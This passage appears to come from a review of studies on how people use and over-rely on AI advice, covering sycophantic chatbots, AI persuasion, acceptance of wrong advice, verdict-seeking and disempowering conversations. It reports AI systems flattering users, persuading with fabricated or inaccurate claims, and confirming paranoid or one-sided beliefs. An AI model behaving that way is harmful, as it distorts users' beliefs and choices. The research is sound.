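The subject of the conversation also matters. A chatbot can calculate the return on a shared fund whichever way the user is leaning. When a user describes a quarrel, it usually has only her account, so it can't correct her about what her friend said. It could still ask how the friend might see things, which the supportive replies tended to leave out. In a preprint with nearly the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts partly because people's opinions about them can change. Someone who is certain that a friend betrayed her might be harder to sway in either direction.

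The studies also measured different things. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices, mostly for real money. Cheng and colleagues recorded what people said they were willing to do, and didn't check whether anyone later apologised. Being less willing to apologise also isn't always bad. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict is some evidence that an apology was due, but for the conflicts discussed in the live chats, no outsider had judged who was at fault.

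The supportive chatbot in the live chats endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did, so its advice resembled what people were getting at the time. But neither study compared using an ordinary chatbot for a personal conflict with using none, so we can't tell from them whether it's better to ask an assistant about a quarrel or just sleep on it.

### Advice about a donation

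In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide in advance how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and some with another participant, while a third group received no advice. The researchers truthfully told participants which kind of adviser they had.

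| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| Average confidence in the decision | 82.7 | 83.4 | 78.7 |

Participants rated the AI almost one standard deviation higher than the human advisers on both rationality and trustworthiness, and found its advice more convincing. Yet none of the differences in donations was statistically significant.

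The people with an AI adviser gave £4.60 less than those without advice, but the results are compatible with anything from a drop of about £10 to a rise of about £1. The researchers calculated that the data favour no difference over a difference by a factor of only 2.4. These results are therefore too weak to establish that AI advice has no effect.

The study's setup may help explain why the AI got high ratings, even though Myers and Everett found that people trust artificial moral advisers less than human ones. The human advisers in this study were untrained strangers, whose ratings would be easier to exceed than those of a friend or a professional. They wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, while the AI wrote 525. More than a third of the people who had a human adviser didn't believe they were talking to a human.

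The AI was also more sycophantic than the human advisers. In Maier and colleagues' comparison, the AI endorsed the person's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47 per cent. Neither the AI nor the human advisers openly challenged the plan in more than 3 per cent of conversations. Maier and colleagues object that most of the human replies in Cheng and colleagues' comparison came from Reddit, where people are expected to argue. Their own comparison avoids that problem.

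The model's readiness to go along with people may explain why donations hardly changed. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But the amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.7, almost the same as the £35.9 that human advisers suggested. From testing the model on its own, one would have expected very generous advice, but in conversation it adapted to the person it was advising.

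### When the AI is trying to persuade

An AI instructed to raise money had a much larger effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In one, 2,888 people had a text conversation and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Others talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to win donations by giving concrete facts about what donations achieve. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

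Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The other experiments suggest that the AI persuaded people partly by making many factual claims. On British policy questions, AI systems changed people's opinions more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the questions and done about eight hours of paid research. The AI wrote nearly 300 words per message and replied almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about 50 words per message and human typing speed, its advantage disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Conversations with more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

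The AI adviser in the lottery study wrote eight times as much as the human advisers without detectably changing donations, so length alone can't explain the contrast between the two studies. The persuader used its facts to get a larger donation, while the adviser mostly started from the person's own plan and helped her feel comfortable with it. If a sycophantic adviser steers someone towards what she was going to do anyway, it has little effect on her choice.

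Other differences between the experiments could also matter. Giving up part of a £1 bonus is easier than giving up part of £97. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, but this may not explain much, because the labels in Cheng and colleagues' experiment made little difference. The experiments also used different charities and models. A cleaner test would use one model for both tasks, with the same donation at stake.

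The persuader's effect on donations didn't last. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they donated. The AI's effect on policy opinions lasted slightly better, falling from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading would do little to help the director, because the grant would already have gone out.

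She also can't see an assistant's instructions. An assistant on the hen campaign's website could look like a neutral adviser but be instructed to win the grant, which is close to what Forethought meant by a "fallen angel". Even with an assistant she trusts, she could open two new conversations and ask for the best case for a different grant in each, without saying which she prefers. The assistant would then be less able to simply agree with her, though none of these experiments tested this precaution.

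### Feeling surer about a choice

In the 30-task experiment, participants estimated the probability that their choice was within a small margin of the best one for them. After a conversation with the baseline chatbot, this certainty rose by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and by 0.12 on subjective tasks. Participants had some reason to be more certain on tasks with a correct answer, because their errors also shrank, but nobody can check whether the added certainty was justified on subjective tasks.

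Conlon and Schwardmann go too far when they conclude from the rise in certainty on subjective tasks that people learned something useful and that the chatbot improved those decisions. A chatbot could produce the same rise by telling people that their plans were sensible. Their more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the baseline did but reduced errors less on tasks with a correct answer, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. Similarly, people whom a supportive AI backed in a quarrel came away more certain that they were right. The lottery study found no clear change in confidence, since the four or five extra points among people with an adviser could be due to chance.

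If the director feels surer after talking to an assistant, she should ask herself what she knows now that she didn't know before. She has learned something if the assistant pointed out that the campaign needs a better than one in three chance of success to beat the health programme. If it only called her plan thoughtful, her extra confidence has no basis. She could also wait a week and see whether she still agrees with her decision. Asking people later whether they still stand by their choices would be a better test of a subjective decision than asking how sure they feel straight after a chat, but neither Conlon and Schwardmann nor Maier and colleagues did this.

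## Following advice that is wrong

The donation experiments couldn't count mistakes because nobody can say how much of a lottery prize a person ought to give away. But many questions within a decision do have a right answer. The director can look up whether a charity is legally registered, or wait to see whether the supermarkets give up caged eggs. For questions like these, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. People rely on the assistant too much when they accept incorrect advice and too little when they reject correct advice.

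Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is what a person does with the advice. Someone can distrust an assistant and still copy its answer because checking it would take hours.

### A hundred grant applications

Suppose the foundation receives 100 applications, and the director has to decide whether each applicant is legally eligible. The assistant is right about 80 of them. On her own, she would be right about 70. If their errors are independent, the applications divide like this:

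| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Director right | 56 | 14 |
| Director wrong | 24 | 6 |

If she always follows the assistant, she gets 80 cases right. If she can tell who is right whenever they disagree, she gets 56 + 24 + 14 = 94. In the last six cases they agree on the wrong answer, so no disagreement alerts her to the error.

The figure of 94 depends on her errors being independent of the assistant's. If she would also be wrong about all 20 applications that the assistant gets wrong, she can't get more than 80 right, however well she judges its advice. This could easily happen if both of them rely on the same misleading document.

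They disagree about 38 applications, and the assistant is right about 24 of them and wrong about 14. She gains one correct answer over always following the assistant each time she rejects wrong advice, and loses one each time she rejects right advice. To beat the assistant, she has to reject more wrong answers than right ones, even though there are fewer of them. If she can't tell them apart and rejects half of each, she gets 80 + 7 − 12 = 75. So a person and an assistant can easily do worse together than the assistant would alone.

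Suppose she does somewhat better, accepting 18 of the 24 right answers and 7 of the 14 wrong ones, for a total of 81. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes such behaviour with two measures. Relative positive AI reliance is the share of right advice she accepts after first disagreeing, here 18/24 = 0.75. Relative positive self-reliance is the share of wrong advice she rejects, here 7/14 = 0.5. A simpler measure, the switch fraction, is the share of all 38 disagreements in which she changes her answer to match the assistant's, here 25/38 = 0.66. It doesn't distinguish switches to right answers from switches to wrong ones.

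### The consultants trial

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known trial of professionals following wrong AI advice, run in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and an early model, GPT-4. About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more of the work than those without it, and graders rated the quality of their work about a third higher.

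The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without considerable human guidance. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training in using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
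| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Across the two AI groups, the share of correct recommendations was 19 percentage points lower than without AI. The training given to one of these groups seems to have made things worse, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated the consultants with AI as more coherent even when their recommendation was wrong, so a manager reading these reports would have had trouble picking out the bad ones.

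The researchers chose a task that GPT-4 would fail, so the 19 points don't measure how often AI misleads consultants. Current models may well solve that task. But the two tasks seemed about equally hard to the people doing them, and consultants couldn't easily tell which one GPT-4 could handle. In more recent experiments, researchers plant the errors themselves, so they don't need to find a task that is too hard for the latest model.

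### Why people miss the errors

Checking takes time, and most checks find no error. If the director needs ten minutes to check an application, checking all 100 takes nearly 17 hours and finds 20 errors, or 50 minutes per error. If she first answers them all herself and checks only the 38 disagreements, she finds 14 errors at 27 minutes each, not counting the time she spent on her own answers. She also misses the six errors that she and the assistant share.

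People catch fewer errors when checking takes more work. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which 21 people reviewed an assistant's plans for everyday decisions. Six people noticed that one plan broke a requirement they could read on the screen, but only one noticed that another plan misreported a fact they could check only against its source.

Automation bias is the tendency to adopt advice from an automated system without checking it independently. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies of it in aviation, medicine and the military. According to Okumura (2026) in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, they explained it as a problem of limited attention, with people especially likely to skip checks when they had many other things to think about.

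People behave similarly with chatbots. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a language model's answers while people worked on quizzes, article summaries and travel plans. According to a summary of the study in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), those of the 77 participants who relied most on the model tended not to read the task properly and to paste in whole paragraphs. They also accepted misinformation after hesitating over it. Zheng and colleagues' main experiment suggests that hesitation offers little protection. People who said afterwards that they had noticed the specific error accepted the faulty paragraph 24 per cent of the time, but those who had only suspected a problem accepted it 90 per cent of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing.

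Fluent argument makes wrong advice more persuasive. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 two-option questions, half of them about physics, and then consult an AI adviser about five of them. In one experiment, the adviser gave the wrong answer to the last of the five, which the student had answered correctly with about 95 per cent confidence. The share of students who switched to the wrong answer was 17 per cent when the adviser only stated it in a single line and 42 per cent when it could argue for it in conversation. Flattery, which is closely related to sycophancy, was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

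Asking an assistant for advice can also lead it to omit warnings the user needs. Okumura gave four models released in 2026 the same statistics, which showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, the models withheld a causal conclusion in at least 91.7 per cent of responses. When it asked for practical advice, they did so in 6.7 to 18.3 per cent. Asking them to reconsider the causal relationships restored that caution in at least 71.4 per cent of cases. The experiment did not test readers, so it can't show how many people the missing warnings would mislead. But the director can ask that follow-up question with almost no effort, for example when an assistant recommends the hen campaign because funded campaigns tend to succeed.

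### Learning that the adviser is wrong

People could learn from experience which assistants to believe, but only if they find out when the advice was wrong. Jones and colleagues tested this by having the adviser give the right answer in all of the first four conversations or the wrong answer in all four. Only some of the students found out the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many students then followed wrong advice on the fifth question despite being confident in their own correct answer.

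| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Student learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Student didn't | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row from the adviser had no detectable effect, since the difference between 38 and 48 per cent could be chance. The students had read a warning that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. With feedback, they learned quickly, but two thirds of those whose adviser had been right four times then abandoned a correct answer on its advice.

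The students could sometimes tell right advice from wrong. In the first conversation, when the adviser had no record, right advice persuaded them 84 per cent of the time on questions they felt sure about, and wrong advice 57 per cent. With those rates, the director would get about 82 of her 100 applications right, slightly better than if she always followed the assistant. On questions that students were unsure about, right advice was no more persuasive than wrong advice, and about 79 per cent of advice persuaded them. If right and wrong advice both persuaded her at that rate, she would get 78 right. People seem able to improve on an assistant's advice mainly where they already know something about the subject.

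These figures probably exaggerate the danger of ordinary mistakes. Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to argue for its assigned answer as persuasively as it could and allowed it to make things up. An assistant that is honestly mistaken may hedge more. The comparison between students with and without feedback is more reliable, because both groups faced the same adviser. It is discouraging for the director because she won't learn about the supermarkets until the end of 2028.

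### Explanations, forced thinking and expressions of doubt

Asking the assistant for its reasons may not protect people from wrong advice. In their review of earlier research, Zheng and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that explanations can make people accept right and wrong recommendations alike, without improving the team's performance. For example, if explanations raise the director's acceptance of all disputed advice, whether right or wrong, from 70 to 80 per cent, her score on the applications rises only from 77 to 78. It rises because the assistant is more accurate than she is, and would fall if the assistant were less accurate than she is.

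Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can also be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process. Sources give the director something to check. According to Zheng and colleagues' review, sources can help people reject wrong answers, but both sources and explanations can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

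Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by requiring them to commit to their own answer first. Zheng and colleagues cite work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) as evidence that such methods can reduce overreliance but that people like them less. A company that wants satisfied users therefore has a reason to leave these methods out. Committing first also does not always prevent overreliance. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments all recorded an answer and a confidence level before they met the adviser, and many still gave up correct answers. Answering first does give the director a list of disagreements to investigate.

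The assistant could also express doubt in the first person, with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". The same review reports that this can make people rely less on a language model's answers. That helps only if the doubt appears mostly on wrong answers. Suppose the assistant adds the phrase to every answer, and the director goes from following all its advice to rejecting a tenth of the advice she disagrees with. On average, she avoids 1.4 errors but makes 2.4 new ones, so her score falls from 80 to 79.

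### Withholding advice

An assistant that can estimate when it is likely to be wrong could withhold advice in those cases, which researchers call abstention. Suppose it abstains on 20 of the 100 applications, including 12 of the 20 it would have got wrong. It gets 72 of the other 80 right. If the director gets her usual 70 per cent of the remaining 20 right, that adds 14, for a total of 86, compared with the assistant's 80, and she doesn't have to spot any of its errors.

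That calculation assumes she responds to the remaining advice as before. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to an AI's advice when it sometimes abstains. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, each with two good options and two or three bad ones. For roughly half the participants, the AI always gave advice. The others were told that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, and they twice saw the message "No advice available." Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and the table shows how often people changed their answer to follow it.

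| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Highest self-rated expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention affected self-rated experts and everyone else differently, though the small fall among everyone else could be chance. The self-rated experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained. When it always gave advice, they accepted less of it as the session went on, even though the advice was always sound, and abstention seems to have prevented that decline. How expert people thought they were predicted their response, but their actual accuracy didn't.

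The experiment is evidence about people who rely on AI too little. Accepting more advice was an improvement for them, and an exploratory analysis suggests that their final answers became more accurate. But all the advice was good and the AI abstained at random, so nobody had a chance to reject a wrong recommendation. People who become more receptive to advice might also accept more of the errors that the AI still makes.

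### Clarifying questions

Asking about a user's preferences before answering can help an assistant fit its advice to her better, but it can also make her less careful with the advice. In Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, 180 people reviewed plans for decisions such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat. Each person saw three plans, two of which broke one of the stated requirements. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences for each plan.

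| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the plans suited people better after the questions, and requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19 to 11 per cent. But acceptance of faulty plans rose almost as much as acceptance of correct ones, so there is no sign that people got better at telling them apart.

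Each plan had three parts, and the assistant asked questions about two of them. For the smart lock, it might ask whether the person wanted to install it herself. The faulty plan respected her answer but scheduled the lock to arrive in two weeks, although the brief required installation within one. People accepted 60 per cent of plans with an error in a part they had answered a question about, compared with 43 per cent when the error was elsewhere. They also described the error less often in their requests for changes (23 per cent against 37 per cent).

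A question about one part of the task therefore made people more likely to miss errors in that part, but there was little sign of an effect on the rest. People who had answered questions accepted 59 per cent of faulty paragraphs on the topic they hadn't been asked about, compared with 57 per cent among people who got no questions.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make that part of the task feel settled, or people may read a paragraph less closely once they recognise their own preference in it. The experiment can't distinguish between them. Participants who were asked questions were more satisfied and felt less need to double-check, but they didn't rate the assistant as more trustworthy, so a developer who monitored only trust would have missed the change. None of the participants had to live with a bad choice of flat, and people might read more carefully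 if they did.

### Tools that give probabilities and weights

The experiments by Jones, Zheng, Wolczynski and their colleagues all gave people answers or plans they could accept or reject. None tested an assistant that gives probabilities and weights, so applying their results to the director's two grants takes some guesswork.

Committing first carries over most easily. For numerical advice, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure called weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the assistant's number:

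weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the director moves from 0.2 to 0.35 after seeing the assistant's 0.4, her weight of advice is 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75. This doesn't show whether she moved too far. To find out, she would have to record her first estimate, the assistant's estimate and her final estimate for many forecasts, then compare their Brier scores. If her final estimates score worse than the assistant's, she would do better to copy the assistant's.

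Feedback should help with probabilities too, but much more slowly. The students in Jones and colleagues' study could learn from four answers because each was plainly right or wrong, whereas a forecast of 0.4 fits either result. The director could practise on questions that resolve within weeks, but an assistant that forecasts those well may still do badly on a two-year campaign.

An assistant that gives probabilities needs a separate way to express doubt about its forecasts, because a 0.4 chance that a campaign will succeed expresses doubt only about the campaign. The assistant could report how accurate it has been on similar questions, or abstain if it has no such record. An explanation of the 0.4 may persuade the user even if the forecast is poor, but a list of the earlier campaigns it was based on would let the user check the base rate.

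The result on clarifying questions is a particular concern for weights, because an assistant can elicit preferences only by asking about them. If it asks how much her donors' wishes matter and enters her answer of 3 in the table, she may not notice that the scores in that row run from 0 to 100 while the others run from 0 to 10. She can find that mistake without settling any moral question, and she should check the rows she was asked about first. But there is no established correct answer to compare the 3 with, so if the assistant had suggested it, she couldn't check whether she was right to accept it.

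## Asking an AI to judge or decide: how common it is and what it does

When a question has no correct answer, researchers can study people's reliance on an assistant by looking at what people ask it for, since there are no accepted errors to count. The director might ask for the arguments on each side about how much weight to give her donors' wishes, or just for a number to copy into her table.

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, call the second kind of request oracle use. The user treats a language model as an authority on a subjective personal question and asks it to supply the interpretation, verdict, decision or wording. The researchers, whose lead author also led the study of advice about quarrels, describe four oracle roles. They pair each with a role in which the model helps but leaves the judgement to the user. The director could ask for any of the eight:

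| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Is the chair angry with me?" | Contextualizer: "What are some ways to read the chair's email?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Would it be wrong to spend this money on hens?" | Deliberator: "What would people say for and against spending it on hens?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Which grant should I make?" | Strategist: "What are my options, and where could each lead?" |
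| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write to the health programme and turn it down." | Editor: "Here is my letter. Make it kinder." |

The first two rows concern the user's beliefs, and the last two concern her actions. Asking an oracle question differs from delegating, because the director can ask which grant to make and then reject the recommendation.

If the recommendation disappoints the director, her reaction may be useful. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's feelings about the result of a coin toss reflected preferences they had stated earlier, which suggests that a toss can help people notice what they already want. Unlike a coin, though, a chatbot may talk her out of her disappointment by giving confident reasons tailored to her situation.

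### How often people ask for a verdict

Cheng and colleagues counted these requests by having a language model assign each message to one of the eight roles or to none. Its labels agreed with those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The count included only explicit requests, not messages that just said "I feel sad."

They began with about 68,000 prompts from two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and ThoughtTrace contains conversations that 1,058 people had with various models in 2026. After a first filter removed purely impersonal prompts from WildChat, 18 per cent of the rest fitted one of the eight roles, compared with 38 per cent of the prompts in ThoughtTrace. The table shows how many of those requests were oracle use.

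| Task | WildChat | ThoughtTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people, or judging right and wrong | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Choosing what to do | 44% | 45% |
| Writing | 56% | 52% |

People who wanted to understand a friend's message almost always asked what it meant and hardly ever asked for several possible readings. When choosing what to do, they asked for options slightly more often than for a decision.

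In WildChat, interpreter and evaluator requests grew as a share of personal questions, while strategist requests declined. As a share of all prompts, only the rise in interpreter requests was statistically significant.

The public collections may not be typical of private use, so Cheng and colleagues also asked people to donate their chat histories. Of 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. They donated about 140,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Oracle use made up a steadily growing share of their personal questions, with the clearest increases in interpreter and decision-maker requests.

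Oracle use rose from 7.3 per cent of donated messages in the first three months to 13.0 per cent in the most recent period, but this trend could be chance. The first period contains only 82 messages from three people, of which six were oracle requests. The latest contains 23,714 messages from all 52 donors, including an average of about 59 oracle requests per donor. People certainly asked for more verdicts, largely because they were using chatbots much more for everything.

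The donors had to be regular users of AI for personal matters, so 13 per cent is probably too high for the general public. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's maker Anthropic, covers a broader group. It found that in roughly 6 per cent of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, people asked what they should do in their own lives. About three quarters of these conversations concerned health, careers, relationships or money. The two figures measure different things, since Anthropic counted whole conversations and included requests for help in thinking a choice through. It also left out some oracle use, such as asking what a friend's message meant.

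### What people think they ask for

Before donating their messages, the 52 people ranked the roles they used AI for by frequency. Only 12 correctly named their most common one. As a group, they ranked decision-maker fourth, although it was the most common role in their messages. They ranked deliberator second, although it was the second least common.

The survey's design may explain part of this gap. The survey described the deliberator role as "Help me get more information to make a judgment", and some people may have ticked this because they often asked factual questions, which the classifier did not count. It also asked about the past six months, while some of the histories went back years. Misunderstanding is less likely to explain why people ranked the decision-maker role so low, because the survey described it plainly as "Decide what I should do".

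After seeing charts of their own use, 35 of the 52 expressed surprise. Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount and four said they used it too little. The most common plan, which 19 people mentioned, was to rely less on AI for verdicts.

Cheng and colleagues tried not to influence these answers and never mentioned possible harms. But their charts described oracle use as "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative as "Help me work it out myself", and most people would rather be described the second way. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone later changed their habits.

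### What leads people to ask

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people treat an AI differently from a person. They had 520 people discuss a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to accept a job offer or contact a friend they had lost touch with. About half knew they were talking to an AI. The others thought they were talking to another participant, but it was an AI pretending to be one. Both groups talked to the same three models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

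| Oracle use | Known AI | Supposed human |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all messages | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| Share of first messages | 29.7% | 26.4% |
| People who sent at least one such message | 65.4% | 51.2% |

The difference became clear only after the AI had begun to reply, and in first messages it could be chance. This makes the overall result harder to interpret. If people asked an AI for more verdicts simply because they expected more from it, the difference should have been clear from the start. The models pretending to be human had different instructions and probably wrote differently, so their style may have discouraged such requests.

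People who asked for a verdict also changed their minds more. Those who sent at least one oracle message moved an average of 1.16 points on the scale that recorded which way they were leaning, compared with 0.89 for everyone else, but they may have been less decided to begin with. The two experimental groups moved by almost the same amount, 1.03 points with a known AI and 1.06 with a supposed human, but this doesn't help to settle whether asking for a verdict caused the larger shift. Even if it caused the whole difference of 0.27 points, a rise of 14 percentage points in the share of people asking would increase a group's average by only about 0.04 points, which chance could easily hide.

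A second experiment gives better evidence that a chatbot's behaviour affects what people ask it. The experiment randomly assigned 1,015 people to talk regularly for three weeks to a sycophantic, challenging or balanced chatbot. Cheng and colleagues analysed the 95,405 messages and found that oracle use made up 5.4 per cent of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5 per cent to the challenging one and 4.4 per cent to the balanced one.

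Surprisingly, disagreement had as large an effect as flattery. This may be because both the sycophantic and the challenging chatbot gave more verdicts than the balanced one, and people learned to ask for them. Over the three weeks, though, people increasingly asked the sycophantic chatbot to interpret situations and the challenging one to judge right and wrong.

The effect is small, at about one extra oracle request per hundred messages. Oracle use rose significantly over time with the sycophantic chatbot. It also seemed to rise a little with the balanced one, though not significantly, so these results don't establish that the trends differed.

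### Two ways to get fewer verdicts

If chatbots encourage oracle use by giving verdicts, developers could train or instruct them to give fewer. Cheng and colleagues call an answer oracular if it supplies the interpretation, decision or wording itself. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, advising her to do one is oracular, even if the advice is backed by good evidence, but describing what PhD programmes involve is not.

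The first remedy is to tell the model what the user wants. The researchers added a sentence to each prompt stating the user's goal. Saying that she wanted to work the matter out herself consistently reduced oracular answers, saying that she wanted to learn something lasting reduced them slightly, and saying that she wanted a fast answer increased them.

When each model could choose which of the three goals applied, three commercial models assumed in 49 to 58 per cent of cases that the user wanted a fast answer, compared with 0 to 8 per cent for four small models that anyone can download. Asking models to think more generally about the user's long-term goals didn't reduce oracular answers. The director can use the version that worked by adding "I want to work this out myself" to her question.

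The second remedy is preference training. For each of 6,821 prompts, Cheng and colleagues took an oracular answer and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a less oracular one. They then trained the four small models to favour the less oracular answer. This reduced oracular answers about as much as prompting did, without the user having to ask.

Both remedies have drawbacks. A program that scores answer quality gave the lowest scores to the models that had become least oracular. The retrained models asked more clarifying questions, which the program may have scored as less helpful. Those questions may also be risky, since people who had answered questions about their preferences before reading a plan were more likely to accept it when it was faulty.

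People had mixed views too. In a test with 198 raters, those who chose the answer they preferred picked the less oracular one 46 per cent of the time. Those who imagined wanting to reason about the situation and form their own interpretation picked it 53 per cent of the time. So less oracular answers can appeal more to people who want to think for themselves than to people who want help now. But both results are close to an even split, and the answers came from small models. A stronger model might be able to leave the judgement to the user without making its answer less useful.

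### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Oracle use describes what people ask for. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) also looked at how the AI responded and how that might affect the user. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

They say that a conversation disempowers someone if it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own or her actions less consistent with her values. They call these three effects reality distortion, value judgement distortion and action distortion. An assistant could affect the director in each of these ways:

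- It assures her, without evidence, that the chair is plotting to replace her, and she believes it.
- It tells her that promises to donors don't matter, and she adopts this view although it conflicts with what she cares about.
- It writes an angry letter to the chair, and she sends it although she values being fair to him.

A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could lead to one of these effects. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls prescriptions and knows more about the illness, which creates a potential for harm even if she always acts in the patient's interest.

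Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. But at the rate for reality distortion, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for it.

Personal subjects had much higher rates. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5 per cent of those about health or society. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. These figures include moderate cases, so they aren't comparable with the 0.076 per cent.

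In the most worrying cases of reality distortion, Claude confirmed people's beliefs that spies or relatives were conspiring against them. The distortion usually grew during the conversation because people built new claims on each confirmation. In cases of value judgement distortion, Claude often called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. In cases of action distortion, Claude most often wrote messages for people to send to someone they were dating, and they came back repeatedly for the next one. In all three kinds, users generally asked for this help and seldom objected to the answers.

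For values and actions, the ratings depend mainly on how much the user delegates to the AI, not on whether the advice is good. If someone asks an AI whether to leave an abusive partner, follows its advice and ends up safer, the conversation could still count as having disempowerment potential.

### Conversations that people regretted

Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that a distortion had actually occurred, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations (about 720) and of action distortion in 0.018 per cent (about 270). They found no cases of value judgement distortion.

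In the cases where people acted, they had typically sent a partner, relative or former partner a message that Claude had drafted or helped to plan. Some regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Others had acted on false beliefs by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of them still held the beliefs and expressed no regret.

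The researchers think these counts are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to the same conversation to say so. That is plausible, but the counts could also be too high, because even a low error rate can add many false cases when real ones are so rare. If the classifier wrongly found a regretted action in one of every 10,000 conversations, it would produce 150 false cases, more than half of the 270.

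### Approval ratings

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had rated an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for every kind of distortion.

Conversations with signs of actual action distortion, however, were rated well below average, as one would expect when people express regret. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs were still rated above average, presumably because those users didn't know the beliefs were false. A developer who looked only at ratings would therefore miss these cases.

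A high rating doesn't prove that people prefer being disempowered, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and most people never rate anything. In Cheng and colleagues' test, raters compared pairs of answers and slightly preferred the oracular one.

Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, a program that learns to predict which answers people like. To see whether this encourages disempowering answers, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke them and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They picked the answers that one of Anthropic's preference models scored highest. Selecting answers this way didn't change the share of disempowering ones much.

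Disempowerment potential also became more common over the year in conversations that users rated, especially from about June 2025. Personal subjects came up more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects. New versions of Claude appeared at about that time. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right.

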